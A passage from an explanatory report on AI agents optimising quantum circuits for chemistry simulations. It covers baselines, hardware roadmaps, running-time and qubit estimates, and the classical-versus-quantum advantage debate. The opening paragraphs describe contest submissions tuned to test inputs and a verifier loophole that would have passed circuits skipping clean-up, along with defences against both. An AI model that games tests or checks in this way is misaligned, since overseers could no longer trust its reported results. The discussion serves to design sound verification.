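Testing also allows subtle cheating. Crichigno and Flammia report that earlier contests produced approximate circuits tuned to the test inputs. Khattar and colleagues try to prevent this by generating the test inputs from a fingerprint of the submitted circuit combined with a secret number, so that any change to the circuit changes the tests. Gu and colleagues' elliptic-curve task openly allows a circuit to fail 20 of 100,000 tests, according to 林. Such failures are tolerable in an attack on encryption, because a wrong key is easy to recognise and the machine can try again, but a chemist has no such easy way to recognise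 a wrong energy.

Exact checks remove the sampling problem, but the checker can have loopholes, just as a Lean specification can. A draft verifier in Crichigno and Flammia's project checked only the phases a circuit produced, not what it did to the qubits, so it would have passed circuits that used half the resources by skipping their clean-up. Testing it on a deliberately broken example exposed the mistake before the search began.

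Testing is still a useful way to search, and it seems to produce most of the improvement where it can be applied. In Google's arcsine problem, agents using only fast tests reduced the computational resources required about 260-fold from a baseline published in 2018. Adding Lean then increased the reduction to 290-fold.

### How new are the ideas?

Most of the main ideas in the two chemistry circuits have earlier published versions, including the copied coordinates, the unit charges, the sampling of 1/r and the one-hot registers. The agents did more than look these up, though. The published version of one-hot encoding had performed slightly worse than the usual tables, and the agents had to work out one that performed better. People usually build on earlier work too, and the 2025 P450 design also combined two older methods. The agents' chemistry work looks like the skilled engineering found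 in most papers in this field.

The case for originality is stronger outside chemistry, in the agents' circuit for searching a list with many queries at once. Earlier methods split the list into blocks. This circuit instead holds a superposition of whole sets of candidates and steers it towards the sets that contain every remaining target. Shirobokov and colleagues describe this as a new mechanism, and it contributes to savings of up to 2.57-fold.

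### Are the baselines fair?

Google's researchers were partly improving on their own earlier work. Guang Hao Low, who co-wrote the new paper, is also the lead author of the 2025 P450 design and of the 2026 paper that supplied many of the baseline's improvements. Nicholas Rubin and Ryan Babbush, who also co-wrote the new paper, worked with Su and Berry on the 2021 paper behind the copying and unit-charge ideas. Five of the six people who wrote Khattar and colleagues' paper also co-wrote the new one.

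This overlap could bias a comparison, since the same group chose the problem, the rules and the baseline. For P450 it seems to have made the comparison fairer. The group knew where its old estimate could be lowered and applied every later improvement it could find, which reduced the headline figure from about 5.2 to 2.49. The adjusted baseline also leaves out the resources needed to approximate rotations and prepare states, which the new circuit has to include. The 481-qubit circuit is a composite that had not been published as a finished design, but the choices behind it mostly favour the old method.

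The comparison for the light-sensitive molecule is weaker. Its baseline came from an outside group, and although Shirobokov and colleagues credited that group's later improvement in the number of steps, they kept the published 1-norm, which probably rests on a mix-up of units. Both baselines were adjusted in a real effort to be generous, but the adjustments worked better in the other comparison, where the people making them had built the original.

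The size of a saving depends on the baseline, even in an honest comparison. The 37 per cent saving that Crichigno and Flammia report for encoding electrons is relative to the Jordan–Wigner encoding, the oldest standard method. Relative to the best standard encoding they tested, which scores 12,020, the saving is about 11 per cent. They also found that a simple greedy rule beats the published reference for their layout task, and they recorded this before any agent started work.

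Google's paper has no comparison on equal terms. No human team or other AI system has worked from the same P450 specification with similar time and computing power, so nobody can say how much of the saving required these particular agents. A partial test will come from a public competition, with a prize pool of $150,000, that Khattar and colleagues have made from their three benchmarks. The chemistry benchmark uses the same type of factorization and the same kind of rotations as the P450 circuit. They have published a cryptographic fingerprint of their own best solution to each benchmark, so they can't improve those solutions unnoticed, and will release the solutions when the competition ends.

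## How close do the two simulations come to machines that could run them?

The P450 circuit needs slightly more gates than IBM hopes to run on a machine it plans for 2033 or later. The circuit for the light-sensitive molecule needs about a hundred times as many gates as that machine would run, and three times as many qubits as it would have. Both are far larger than the circuits run on protected qubits in 2026 experiments, which contained at most a few hundred T gates.

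### Three levels of machine

Shirobokov and colleagues compare their circuits with three levels of future hardware. They expect the first error-corrected machines to run about a million operations, a figure they take from the physicist John Preskill, who calls such a device a "megaquop machine". A medium-term machine would have about 1,000 logical qubits and run about a billion T gates, while an application-scale machine would have about 10,000 logical qubits and run about 100 billion. Estimates of these limits vary, so the table gives a range for each.

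| | Logical qubits | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of a medium-term machine | 500 to 2,000 | 0.3 to 3 billion |
| P450, before | 481 | 2.26 billion |
| P450, after | 333 | 1.31 billion |
| Limits of an application-scale machine | 5,000 to 20,000 | 30 to 300 billion |
| C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, before | 6,198 | 804 billion |
| C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, after | 6,033 | 100 billion |

Both the old and new P450 circuits would fit into the memory of even a small medium-term machine. The new circuit's gate count is closer to the middle of the range but remains at the same level. The molecule's circuit has moved further, from above even the most optimistic limit for an application-scale machine to the midpoint. The old version would still exceed that limit if both circuits used the same box, because it would then need about 380 billion T gates.

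Measured against a million operations, the P450 circuit is about 1,300 times too long for the first machines, and the molecule's is about 100,000 times too long. These ratios may understate the gaps. The medium-term level is also called "teraquop", meaning a trillion operations, because it counts each of 1,000 qubits in each of a billion steps, including waiting qubits, which can also fail. Counted this way, the P450 circuit has 333 × 1.31 billion, or about 4.4 × 10¹¹, operations, and the molecule's has 6.1 × 10¹⁴. If Preskill's million is counted the same way, the circuits exceed it by factors of about 440,000 and 600 million.

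The more operations a simulation needs, the more reliable each one has to be. At one error per trillion operations, a P450 run would have 0.44 errors on average and about a 65 per cent chance of having none. The molecule's circuit would need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ for a similar chance. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) sets almost exactly this range, 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵, as the long-term target for logical qubit error rates.

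### What machines can do in late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, one of the most accurate quantum computers available, has 98 physical qubits made from trapped ions. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *In the Mountain West, a quantum computing collaboration announces major results*, its two-qubit operations have a fidelity of 99.921 per cent, so roughly eight in 10,000 go wrong.

Error correction has improved on that. In November 2026, *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 per cent on Helios, or one failure in 200,000. If every operation in the P450 circuit failed at that rate, a run would still contain about two million errors.

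An experiment from October gives a better idea of what the chemistry circuits require, because it tested addition, which they also use. *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) describes a program that added numbers of up to five bits on Helios. For one-bit numbers, encoding the program in logical qubits lowered the failure rate from about 3.5 in 1,000 to about 6 in 100,000, although the uncertainty in the second figure is almost as large as the figure itself. Encoding still helped with numbers of up to three bits, but with four bits the encoded program did slightly worse than the unencoded one. These results include only runs in which the machine detected no errors. The P450 circuit performs 228 orbital rotations in each of its 47,487 walk steps, almost 11 million in total, and each rotation involves adding a 13-bit angle.

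IBM and the University of Chicago announced in July 2026 that they had run a larger circuit, with 70 data qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, in about 15 minutes. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes the data qubits as logical qubits with error rates about a tenth of those of the physical qubits. However, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing et al., 2026) explains that the method only detects errors. Extra qubits check for faults during each run, and the researchers discard any run in which a check finds one.

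In a related IBM experiment with 70 qubits and no T gates inside the circuit, only 0.1 per cent of runs survived. At the same error rates, about one run in 10³⁰ would survive a circuit ten times as long. The chemistry circuits therefore need machines that correct errors during the computation. The IBM experiments were also easier to reproduce on classical computers than the experiments' designers had estimated. Qiu and colleagues reproduced two of them on eight graphics processors, producing better samples than the quantum hardware in similar or less time.

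Other recent demonstrations have similar limits. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but its code, too, can only detect errors (Ivezic, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, 2026). Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, but the researchers said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation (Quantum.world, *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, 2026).

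Repairing errors during a run also takes a decoder, software that works out from the checks what went wrong. It must be fast because the next gate may depend on its output. In December, Quantinuum reported a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios, with graphics processors decoding in real time (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). "Universal" means the set of operations includes a gate outside the Clifford family, such as the T gate. Both chemistry circuits need universal fault-tolerant operations with real-time decoding, but on a vastly larger scale.

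### What the companies plan

Shirobokov and colleagues put no dates on their three levels, so the companies' roadmaps are the best available guide to timing. IBM (2025) has announced two error-corrected machines, and its roadmap schedules Starling for 2029 and Blue Jay for "2033+". Quantinuum schedules Sol for 2027 and Apollo for 2029. Quantum Computing Report expects Sol to encode about 100 logical qubits in 192 physical ones, with error rates of around one in 100,000. Buhrman and Langer (2024), in *Technical perspective*, describe Quantinuum's goal for the end of the decade as millions of operations on hundreds of logical qubits.

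| | Planned date | Logical qubits | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Apollo | 2029 | hundreds | millions |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion |
| P450 circuit | | 333 | 1.31 billion T gates |
| C₂₃H₂₀N₃O circuit | | 6,033 | 100 billion T gates |

Starling would have too few qubits for the P450 circuit and could run too few gates, but the shortage of qubits is easier to fix. The most compact circuits that Low and colleagues designed need far fewer qubits but more gates. The P450 circuit already has 13 times as many T gates as Starling could run, so a more compact circuit would worsen the main problem, the number of gates.

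IBM's Blue Jay comes close to running the P450 simulation. It would have six times the necessary qubits, and the simulation needs only 31 per cent more T gates than the machine's limit on operations. Reducing the effective norm to its likely minimum would lower the T-gate count to about 900 million, which is within the limit. But IBM's limit is for operations in general, while Google's count leaves out Clifford gates, which the P450 circuit uses in large numbers. If Clifford gates count towards the limit, Blue Jay would fall well short.

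The dates are goals, and IBM's would require very fast progress. Starling is meant to run 100 million operations, more than 40,000 times the number of two-qubit gates in the July circuit. IBM also doesn't plan to demonstrate magic state distillation, a standard way of preparing the states that T gates use up, until 2028, a year before Starling.

The US defence research agency DARPA is running a programme to assess whether anyone can build a "utility scale" quantum computer by 2033. Quantinuum (2025) has entered a design called Lumos, which would follow Apollo, and has reached its second stage. None of these published plans includes a machine that could hold the molecule's 6,033 logical qubits.

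### Hours for the enzyme, days for the molecule

Low and colleagues' paper contains enough detail to roughly estimate running times and the number of physical qubits needed. It assumes a superconducting machine on which one physical operation in 1,000 goes wrong. Each logical qubit is a square patch of physical qubits protected by the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting code. A patch of "distance" d contains 2d² physical qubits. The machine checks every patch once per microsecond, and a basic logical operation takes d rounds of checks.

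Larger patches are more reliable. During logical operations, the chance of an error in one patch in one round is about

**3.5^(−d) / 30**

Each increase of one in d divides the error rate by 3.5. The chance that a run fails is approximately the error rate multiplied by the number of patches and the number of rounds.

Both chemistry circuits consist mostly of Toffoli gates. If the machine completes one Toffoli every d rounds, keeping the chance of failure below 1 per cent requires patches of distance d = 24 for the P450 circuit and d = 30 for the molecule's. That speed is moderate for Low and colleagues' design, whose fastest layout can run twice as fast during table lookups.

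Preparing the magic state for one Toffoli gate takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 patches for the duration of one logical operation, or fewer patches for longer. Supplying one Toffoli gate per logical operation therefore requires the equivalent of 60 extra patches.

| | P450 | C₂₃H₂₀N₃O |
|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates (T gates ÷ 4) | 328 million | 25.1 billion |
| Time per Toffoli | 24 microseconds | 30 microseconds |
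| T gates per second | 167,000 | 133,000 |
| Running time | 7,900 seconds, or 2.2 hours | 753,000 seconds, or 8.7 days |
| Physical qubits per patch (2d²) | 1,152 | 1,800 |
| Physical qubits for the circuit | 384,000 | 10.9 million |
| Physical qubits for magic states | 69,000 | 108,000 |
| Total | about 450,000 | about 11 million |

At the same speed, the old P450 circuit would take 3.8 hours. The old circuit for the molecule would take about 70 days, or 33 days if the old and new circuits use the same box. The times in the table are for one phase estimation and one femtosecond of motion, and a chemist would need more than one of either.

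The estimate leaves out the lanes a real machine needs to move information between patches, so the true totals would be higher. It also relies on extrapolation, since Low and colleagues simulated patches only up to distance 18. The P450 result is still in line with their own figures for the enzyme cluster FeMoco, which is about the same size. They estimate that the FeMoco run would take just under a day with 200,000 physical qubits, 1.1 hours with 1.1 million, or most of a month with as few as 89,000.

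Helios has 98 physical qubits, and Google researchers recently ran an experiment on up to 105, as Quantum.world reports. The P450 estimate is more than 4,000 times larger, but within the range that some specialists consider feasible. Rojas quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories as saying that a scaled-up version of Helios could do useful fault-tolerant work with "less than a million physical qubits".

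Speed may be a bigger obstacle for trapped-ion machines, which are accurate but generally much slower than superconducting ones. If each round of checks took a millisecond instead of a microsecond, the same P450 run would last three months and the molecule's run 24 years.

More accurate qubits would reduce both the size of the machine and the run time. Low and colleagues consider a distant future in which only one physical operation in 10,000 goes wrong. Patches could then have about half the distance, so they would contain a quarter as many qubits. The P450 machine would need a little over 100,000 physical qubits, and the run could take close to half the time.

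### When qubits times T gates is a poor measure

Spacetime cost gives qubits and gates equal weight, but on a real machine the number of qubits is closer to a fixed limit than the number of gates. A machine can sometimes run a circuit later if it is too long for the current schedule, but it can't run one that needs 6,033 logical qubits if it has only 2,000. Shirobokov and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines and suggest weighting the two differently.

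Both circuits improve under any weighting, but by different amounts.

| Measure | P450 | C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, as reported | C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, same box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits only | 1.44 times | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| T gates only | 1.72 times | 8.0 times | 3.8 times |
| Qubits × T gates | 2.49 times | 8.22 times | 3.9 times |
| Qubits² × T gates | 3.6 times | 8.4 times | 4.0 times |

The agents' work barely changes how large a machine must be to hold the molecule, because nearly all the qubits hold the particles' coordinates. Once a machine that large exists, the saving would shorten the run.

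#### Gates that run side by side

The running times above assume that the machine performs one Toffoli at a time. A machine with enough magic states can perform several gates together if they act on different qubits and don't depend on each other's results. The running time then depends on the number of layers of T gates, known as the T depth. Google's specifications count gates rather than layers, so the agents had no reason to reduce the T depth.

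Running gates in parallel could halve the P450 circuit's run time, if the circuit could use twice the supply of magic states. Doubling the supply would take another 69,000 physical qubits, or 15 per cent more, so the number of physical qubits multiplied by the hours of use would fall by 42 per cent, though the spacetime cost would stay the same. For the molecule, doubling the supply would add only 1 per cent to the size of the machine.

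#### Clifford gates that aren't quite free

In Low and colleagues' most efficient designs, magic states account for only part of the resources used. Table lookups, rotations and moving information take up comparable shares, and much of that work consists of Clifford gates.

This matters for the P450 circuit because its main improvement replaces T gates with Clifford gates. Each walk step needs 228 × 13 = 2,964 angle bits, and each bit can require up to three XORs over parts of the one-hot register. The whole run could therefore need as many as 420 million XORs, compared with 328 million Toffolis. A machine may be able to fold the XORs into measurements it has to make anyway, which would add little time. If each XOR took a separate step, the run would take more than twice as long. The old circuit's lookup tables also involve large numbers of Clifford gates, so it will be unclear which circuit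 does better until someone lays out both on the same physical design.

#### Qubits that mostly wait

An idle qubit also adds as much to the spacetime cost as a busy one. Low and colleagues describe a form of "cold storage" that fits up to 4.5 times as many logical qubits into the same area but makes them slow to access. Their smallest design for FeMoco uses 46,000 physical qubits to store 112 logical ones. They estimate that a more compact code, which needs connections between distant qubits, could do this with 8,600, not counting the equipment for operating on them.

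More compact storage would make the agents' savings slightly larger proportionally, because all the qubits they eliminated were workspace. If the electrons' qubits took up 4.5 times less room, the reduction in memory would rise from 1.44-fold to 1.61-fold for the P450 circuit and from 1.03-fold to 1.10-fold for the molecule.

The molecule's simulation would benefit far more from the storage itself. Packing its 5,616 coordinate qubits at the highest density would reduce the machine from about 11 million physical qubits to about 3 million. That is a best case, because every walk step has to access the coordinates of all 234 particles, and slow access could lengthen the run.

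## Would these simulations tell chemists anything that classical computers cannot?

Running the P450 circuit as specified would probably give chemists little that classical computers can't. It would calculate energies for a model that classical programs already handle fairly well, and the model leaves out effects that determine the chemistry. The light-sensitive molecule is much harder for classical computers to simulate, but the quantum simulation would cover only one femtosecond, a small part of the molecule's reaction.

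### What Compound I does to a drug

Compound I typically transfers its reactive oxygen atom to a drug, which leaves the drug with a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen). The product usually dissolves better in water, so the body can excrete it more easily. In *exa-dmrg*, Langkabel, Tarocco and colleagues (2026) studied this reaction for warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one.

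The reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier, the energy difference between the starting arrangement and the least stable arrangement along the way. Langkabel and colleagues note that an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole, or 2.2 mHa, changes the calculated rate at body temperature tenfold. By the same rule, an error of 1 mHa changes it almost threefold.

The barrier also depends on electron spin. Compound I has three unpaired electrons, two on the iron and oxygen and one mainly on the surrounding ring. The molecule is in its quartet state if all three spins point the same way, and in its doublet state if the spin on the ring points opposite to the other two. The two states have almost the same energy, but they react along different paths with different barriers. Different versions of density functional theory, the most widely used approximate method, give different energy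 orders for the spin states.

The energy order of the states doesn't by itself determine how the enzyme behaves. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 1 mHa, so if the gap is much smaller than that and the molecule can switch between the states, both will be common, whichever has the lower energy. A chemist would then also need the energy barrier for each state.

### A classical solution, with some doubts

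In *Parallel implementation of the Density Matrix Renormalization Group method* (2024), Menczer, van Damme and colleagues calculated the spin states of the same 63-electron, 58-orbital model on a single computer with eight graphics processors. They used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which arranges the orbitals in a chain and gives each one a small set of matrices, one for each way of filling it. To find the amplitude of an electron arrangement, the program picks the matrix for each orbital that matches how that orbital is filled, then multiplies these matrices together.

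The size of the matrices, called the bond dimension, limits how strongly the two ends of the chain can be entangled. With single numbers instead of matrices, the orbitals would be independent. Larger matrices improve the approximation, and large enough ones make it exact. The program improves the matrices a few at a time, sweeping back and forth along the chain until the energy stops falling.

Menczer and colleagues used bond dimensions up to 4,096. At that size the matrices contain at most about 4 billion numbers, compared with 4 × 10³³ amplitudes in the full list. When they extrapolated to infinite bond dimension, the doublet and quartet energies agreed to about 0.1 mHa, while the sextet, a state with five unpaired electrons, lay higher.

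Shirobokov and colleagues accept that DMRG has converged for this model. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*. They rechecked the published sextet energies for smaller models of Compound I and found three that were too high, by at least 31.8, 22.1 and 7.4 mHa. DMRG can appear to have converged when it has settled on the wrong solution. In one of their tests, the energy changed by only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ hartree between sweeps when it was still 22.6 mHa too high.

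For the 58-orbital model, Koh and colleagues used a different method, which builds the state from the most important electron arrangements. With 63 million arrangements included, the missing ones still contributed an estimated 12.6 mHa, far too much to check a gap of 0.1 mHa.

Even an exact solution of the model wouldn't settle the order of the spin states in the real enzyme. Electrons make small adjustments to avoid one another, an effect called dynamic correlation, and many of these adjustments involve orbitals outside the active space, which the model omits. The effect differs between spin states by more than the gap between the doublet and the quartet, so leaving it out can reverse their order.

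*Multireference Second-Order Perturbation Theories Based on Iterative Configuration Interaction with Selection* (2026) shows the problem in a related compound, iron porphyrin, which has the ring and metal without the reactive oxygen. As the active space grew from 28 to 58 orbitals, the calculated gap between two spin states settled at 3.9 kilocalories per mole. But when the calculation included dynamic correlation, the gap depended strongly on the choice of active space and fluctuated around zero.

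Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the spin order remains unresolved, but argue that their circuit improvements will carry over to the larger active spaces needed to resolve it. That seems reasonable, since a larger model would still need orbital rotations and a way to supply their angles. But the reduction may not stay at 2.49-fold, because the one-hot register grows with the number of orbital choices. Nobody has yet published a resource estimate for a model large enough to resolve the spin order.

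### A more accurate energy

The target of 1 mHa is also too loose to separate the doublet from the quartet. Tightening it to 0.1 mHa takes ten times as many walk steps. With the running speed estimated earlier for a superconducting machine, the cost grows as follows:

| Permitted error | Walk steps | T gates | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mHa | 47,487 | 1.31 billion | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1 mHa | about 475,000 | 13 billion | 22 hours |
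| 0.03 mHa | about 1.6 million | 44 billion | 3 days |

An error of 0.1 mHa in each energy is too large to resolve a gap of 0.1 mHa, because the error in their difference is about 0.14 mHa if the two errors are independent. At 0.03 mHa per energy, the error in the difference falls to about 0.04 mHa. The table assumes that each step takes the same amount of computation, although greater accuracy would also require more precise angles and weights. The compressed Hamiltonian would also need to be more accurate unless most of its estimated error of 0.28 mHa, which is larger than the gap, cancels between the two states.

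These times apply only if the computer starts in the true ground state. If it starts in an approximation, the chance that a run finds the ground state equals the squared overlap between the two states, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar they are.

The overlap can be small for a simple starting state. Langkabel and colleagues analysed a cluster with two iron atoms and found that its most important electron arrangement carries about 0.5 per cent of the total weight. Starting from that arrangement would take nearly 200 runs on average. The 120,000 most important arrangements together carry 72 per cent, so starting from all of them would take an average of 1.4 runs. However, the computer would have to prepare a far more complicated state for each run.

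*Quantum Loading of Charge and Spin-Adapted MPS* (2026) describes a way to load DMRG states directly into a quantum computer. For the 58-orbital P450 model, the loaded doublet and sextet states had squared overlaps above 99.9 per cent with the original DMRG states. These overlaps measure only how accurately the states were loaded, and the DMRG states themselves could be wrong. In one of the smaller P450 models, Koh and colleagues compared starting states taken from the correct DMRG solution and from the false one. The squared overlaps of these starting states with a reference state differed by a factor of more than ten billion.

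### The dispute over quantum advantage

The need for a good starting state is central to a wider dispute about whether quantum computers will outperform classical ones in chemistry. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) examined the claim that a quantum computer's lead in finding ground-state energies grows exponentially with the size of the molecule. The claim holds only if, for typical molecules, a quantum computer can easily prepare the starting state and find the energy, and if finding that energy is exponentially hard for every classical method. The paper concluded that nobody had yet found evidence for such an advantage across chemistry, though it didn't rule one out.

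The two requirements tend to conflict. Chemists usually get good starting states from classical calculations, which tend to work best on molecules whose energies classical computers can also find. *Framework for robust quantum speedups in practical correlated electronic structure and dynamics* (2025) notes that the exponential advantage disappears where this pattern holds. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) still treats how to prepare good starting states efficiently for practical problems as an open question.

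A quantum computer could be useful without an exponential advantage, because a classical approximation can give an inaccurate energy and still be a good starting state for phase estimation. Suppose the approximation has a squared overlap of 90 per cent with the ground state, and the rest consists of states that lie 100 mHa higher on average. Its energy is then 10 mHa too high, enough to make a predicted reaction rate wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. Starting from the same approximation, phase estimation would find the correct energy in 1.1 runs on average.

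Whether such cases are common enough to matter depends on how good classical methods become, and they have improved quickly. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated the larger, 76-orbital model of FeMoco in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*. They started from 78,750 possible electron configurations, eliminated most of them with quick calculations, and used increasingly accurate methods on the rest. The main difficulty turned out to be ranking many fairly simple states rather than describing one extremely complicated state.

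Their more cautious estimate of the ground-state energy has an uncertainty of 1.25 kilocalories per mole, or 2 mHa. The DMRG calculations behind it took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. The estimate relies on extrapolation, which no formal theory guarantees. The best energy they computed directly with DMRG was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the extrapolated value. They estimated that avoiding extrapolation would take about 4 billion core hours, or 23 hours on the Frontier supercomputer at its ideal speed, compared with a published estimate of 8.6 hours for a future quantum computer.

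Hardware and software are still reducing the time that classical calculations take. Langkabel and colleagues report that 256 graphics processors can fully converge a DMRG calculation on this FeMoco model at a bond dimension of 10,000 in under a day, though that bond dimension is still too small to reach an accuracy of 1 kilocalorie per mole without extrapolation.

Koh and colleagues compared the prices of quantum and classical computing. They assumed that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would cost $7,000 an hour, the current price of reserving a machine with 36 qubits. The machine they modelled for P450 has about 15 million physical qubits, so the assumption strongly favours quantum computing. Even so, classical computing was cheaper for six of their seven test systems, including the 58-orbital P450 model. For the seventh, FeMoco, the result depended on how they extrapolated the classical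 cost.

For P450, they estimate that the quantum run would take 0.87 days and cost about $146,000. Their results imply a classical cost of at most about $29,000, though this figure also relies on extrapolation because the classical calculation hadn't converged. They based the quantum estimate on the P450 circuit from 2025. Google's new circuit has a third fewer T gates. If the time fell in proportion, the quantum cost would drop to roughly $98,000, still more than three times the classical figure.

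### From one femtosecond to a reaction

The case for a quantum computer is stronger for simulating how electrons and nuclei move together. *Framework for robust quantum speedups* points out that simulating dynamics avoids the overlap problem because it doesn't require finding an unknown ground state. *Mind the gaps* (2025) also describes dynamics as a more plausible route to quantum advantage, since classical methods are much worse at predicting how a quantum system evolves than at finding its static properties.

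Classical computers can calculate the full motion of electrons and nuclei exactly for only the smallest molecules. One common shortcut moves the nuclei along classical paths and lets the electrons jump between energy surfaces. This makes larger molecules manageable, but it handles tunnelling and superpositions of electronic states poorly.

A more accurate method, multiconfigurational time-dependent Hartree (MCTDH), treats the nuclei as quantum particles and describes their motion with a compact set of functions that change over time. *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* notes that this greatly reduces the computation required, which still grows exponentially with the size of the molecule in the worst case. Reactions that strongly violate the Born–Oppenheimer approximation are especially hard to simulate.

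The quantum simulation avoids these approximations, but a femtosecond is too short to show a reaction. A hydrogen atom bonded to oxygen takes about 10 femtoseconds to vibrate once. Vision begins with the twisting of a retinal molecule, which takes about 200 femtoseconds and is one of the fastest light-driven reactions known. Many other reactions take picoseconds (thousands of femtoseconds) or longer.

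The cost of Google's circuit grows in proportion to the simulated time, again at the speed estimated earlier:

| Simulated time | Walk steps | T gates | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 3.33 million | 10¹¹ | 8.7 days |
| 10 femtoseconds | 33 million | 10¹² | 87 days |
| 100 femtoseconds | 333 million | 10¹³ | 2.4 years |
| 200 femtoseconds | 665 million | 2 × 10¹³ | 4.8 years |

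The earlier circuit, recalculated for the same box, would take about nine years to simulate 100 femtoseconds. The new circuit is an improvement, but chemists still couldn't use it in practice without a much faster machine or another large reduction in the computation required. Longer runs would also need slightly more T gates per step, because small errors accumulate over more steps.

### Preparing the molecule and reading the answer

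A complete simulation also has to prepare the molecule's initial state and measure the result, and *End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* gives methods for both. Preparation starts with standard classical calculations of the electrons and the molecule's vibrations. The quantum computer then loads the resulting states, makes the electrons obey the rules for identical particles, and converts everything to the simulation's grid.

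Preparing the starting state for a reaction is often easier than preparing the ground state of a difficult molecule. In many reactions the electrons and nuclei are only weakly correlated at the beginning, so the computer can prepare them separately, and the complicated correlations develop during the simulation. Shirobokov and colleagues leave preparation out of their count because simulating the motion takes orders of magnitude more gates.

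Measuring the particles' positions at the end of a simulation gives a single outcome, such as "the proton has moved" or "the proton hasn't moved". To estimate the probability of each outcome, the chemist has to prepare the molecule, run the simulation and measure the positions many times. Estimating a probability with a standard error of 0.095 can take 28 runs. For 100 femtoseconds of C₂₃H₂₀N₃O, those 28 runs would require 2.8 × 10¹⁴ T gates in total and take 67 years on one machine, although several machines could share the runs.

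A technique called amplitude estimation reduces the number of repetitions. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many repetitions with ordinary sampling, but only about ten times as many with amplitude estimation. But the technique joins the repetitions into one much longer computation, which the machine has to complete without an uncorrected error.

*End-to-End Simulation of Chemical Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* uses amplitude estimation to calculate how often light splits small molecules in the atmosphere. For an error of 0.095, the complete calculations need 3,000 to 8,000 logical qubits and 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ Toffoli gates. If each Toffoli gate takes four T gates, even the smallest calculation needs about 400 times as many T gates as Google's one-femtosecond circuit.

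### From an energy to a prediction

To predict how quickly the body clears a drug, a chemist needs much more than the energy of Compound I. The 58-orbital model doesn't include a drug molecule, so it can't give a reaction barrier. The chemist first has to model the drug inside the enzyme, find the starting arrangement of atoms and the least stable arrangement along the reaction path, and calculate the energy of both for each important spin state.

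Langkabel and colleagues did part of this for warfarin, using a 50-orbital active space and the doublet state. They obtained an energy difference of 38.5 kilocalories per mole, with an extrapolation uncertainty of only 0.6. The result is far too high compared with experiment, and they attribute the error to missing dynamic correlation. If this energy were the barrier in the standard rate formula, one enzyme molecule would need about seven million years to react with one warfarin molecule, whereas the body clears half a dose in roughly two days.

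A quantum computer running the same 50-orbital model would give nearly the same wrong barrier, because the error comes from the model and not from DMRG's accuracy in solving it. Langkabel and colleagues plan to estimate the missing correlation with large coupled-cluster calculations. A quantum computer could handle the most strongly entangled electrons in a similar scheme, while classical methods correct for the rest.

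A chemist would also need to calculate many energies. Suppose the enzyme could attack a drug at three places. One starting arrangement and three barriers, each in two spin states, require eight energies. Repeating the calculation for ten shapes of the moving protein brings the total to 80. At 2.2 hours each, the runs would take a little over a week on one machine, even with perfect starting states and no increase in the size of the model.

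Chemists would still have to convert those energies into rates by accounting for vibrations, the motion of the protein and the surrounding water. The rates would show which product forms fastest at the enzyme. Clearance also depends on how tightly the drug binds, how much of the enzyme a patient has, which other enzymes compete, and how much of the drug reaches the liver. Chemists would have to measure much of this in the laboratory.

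Pocrnic and colleagues point out that for a light-driven reaction, a barrier on a single energy surface may not give a reliable rate, so the chemist has to follow the motion of the particles. The simulation would have to start from the state that light creates, run long enough for the electron and protons to move, and show how often each product forms. Google's specification also places the molecule alone in an empty box, whereas in a solar device a liquid or solid would surround it. Adding ten water molecules would add 130 particles, require another 3,120 logical qubits, and raise the number of T gates roughly three- or fourfold.
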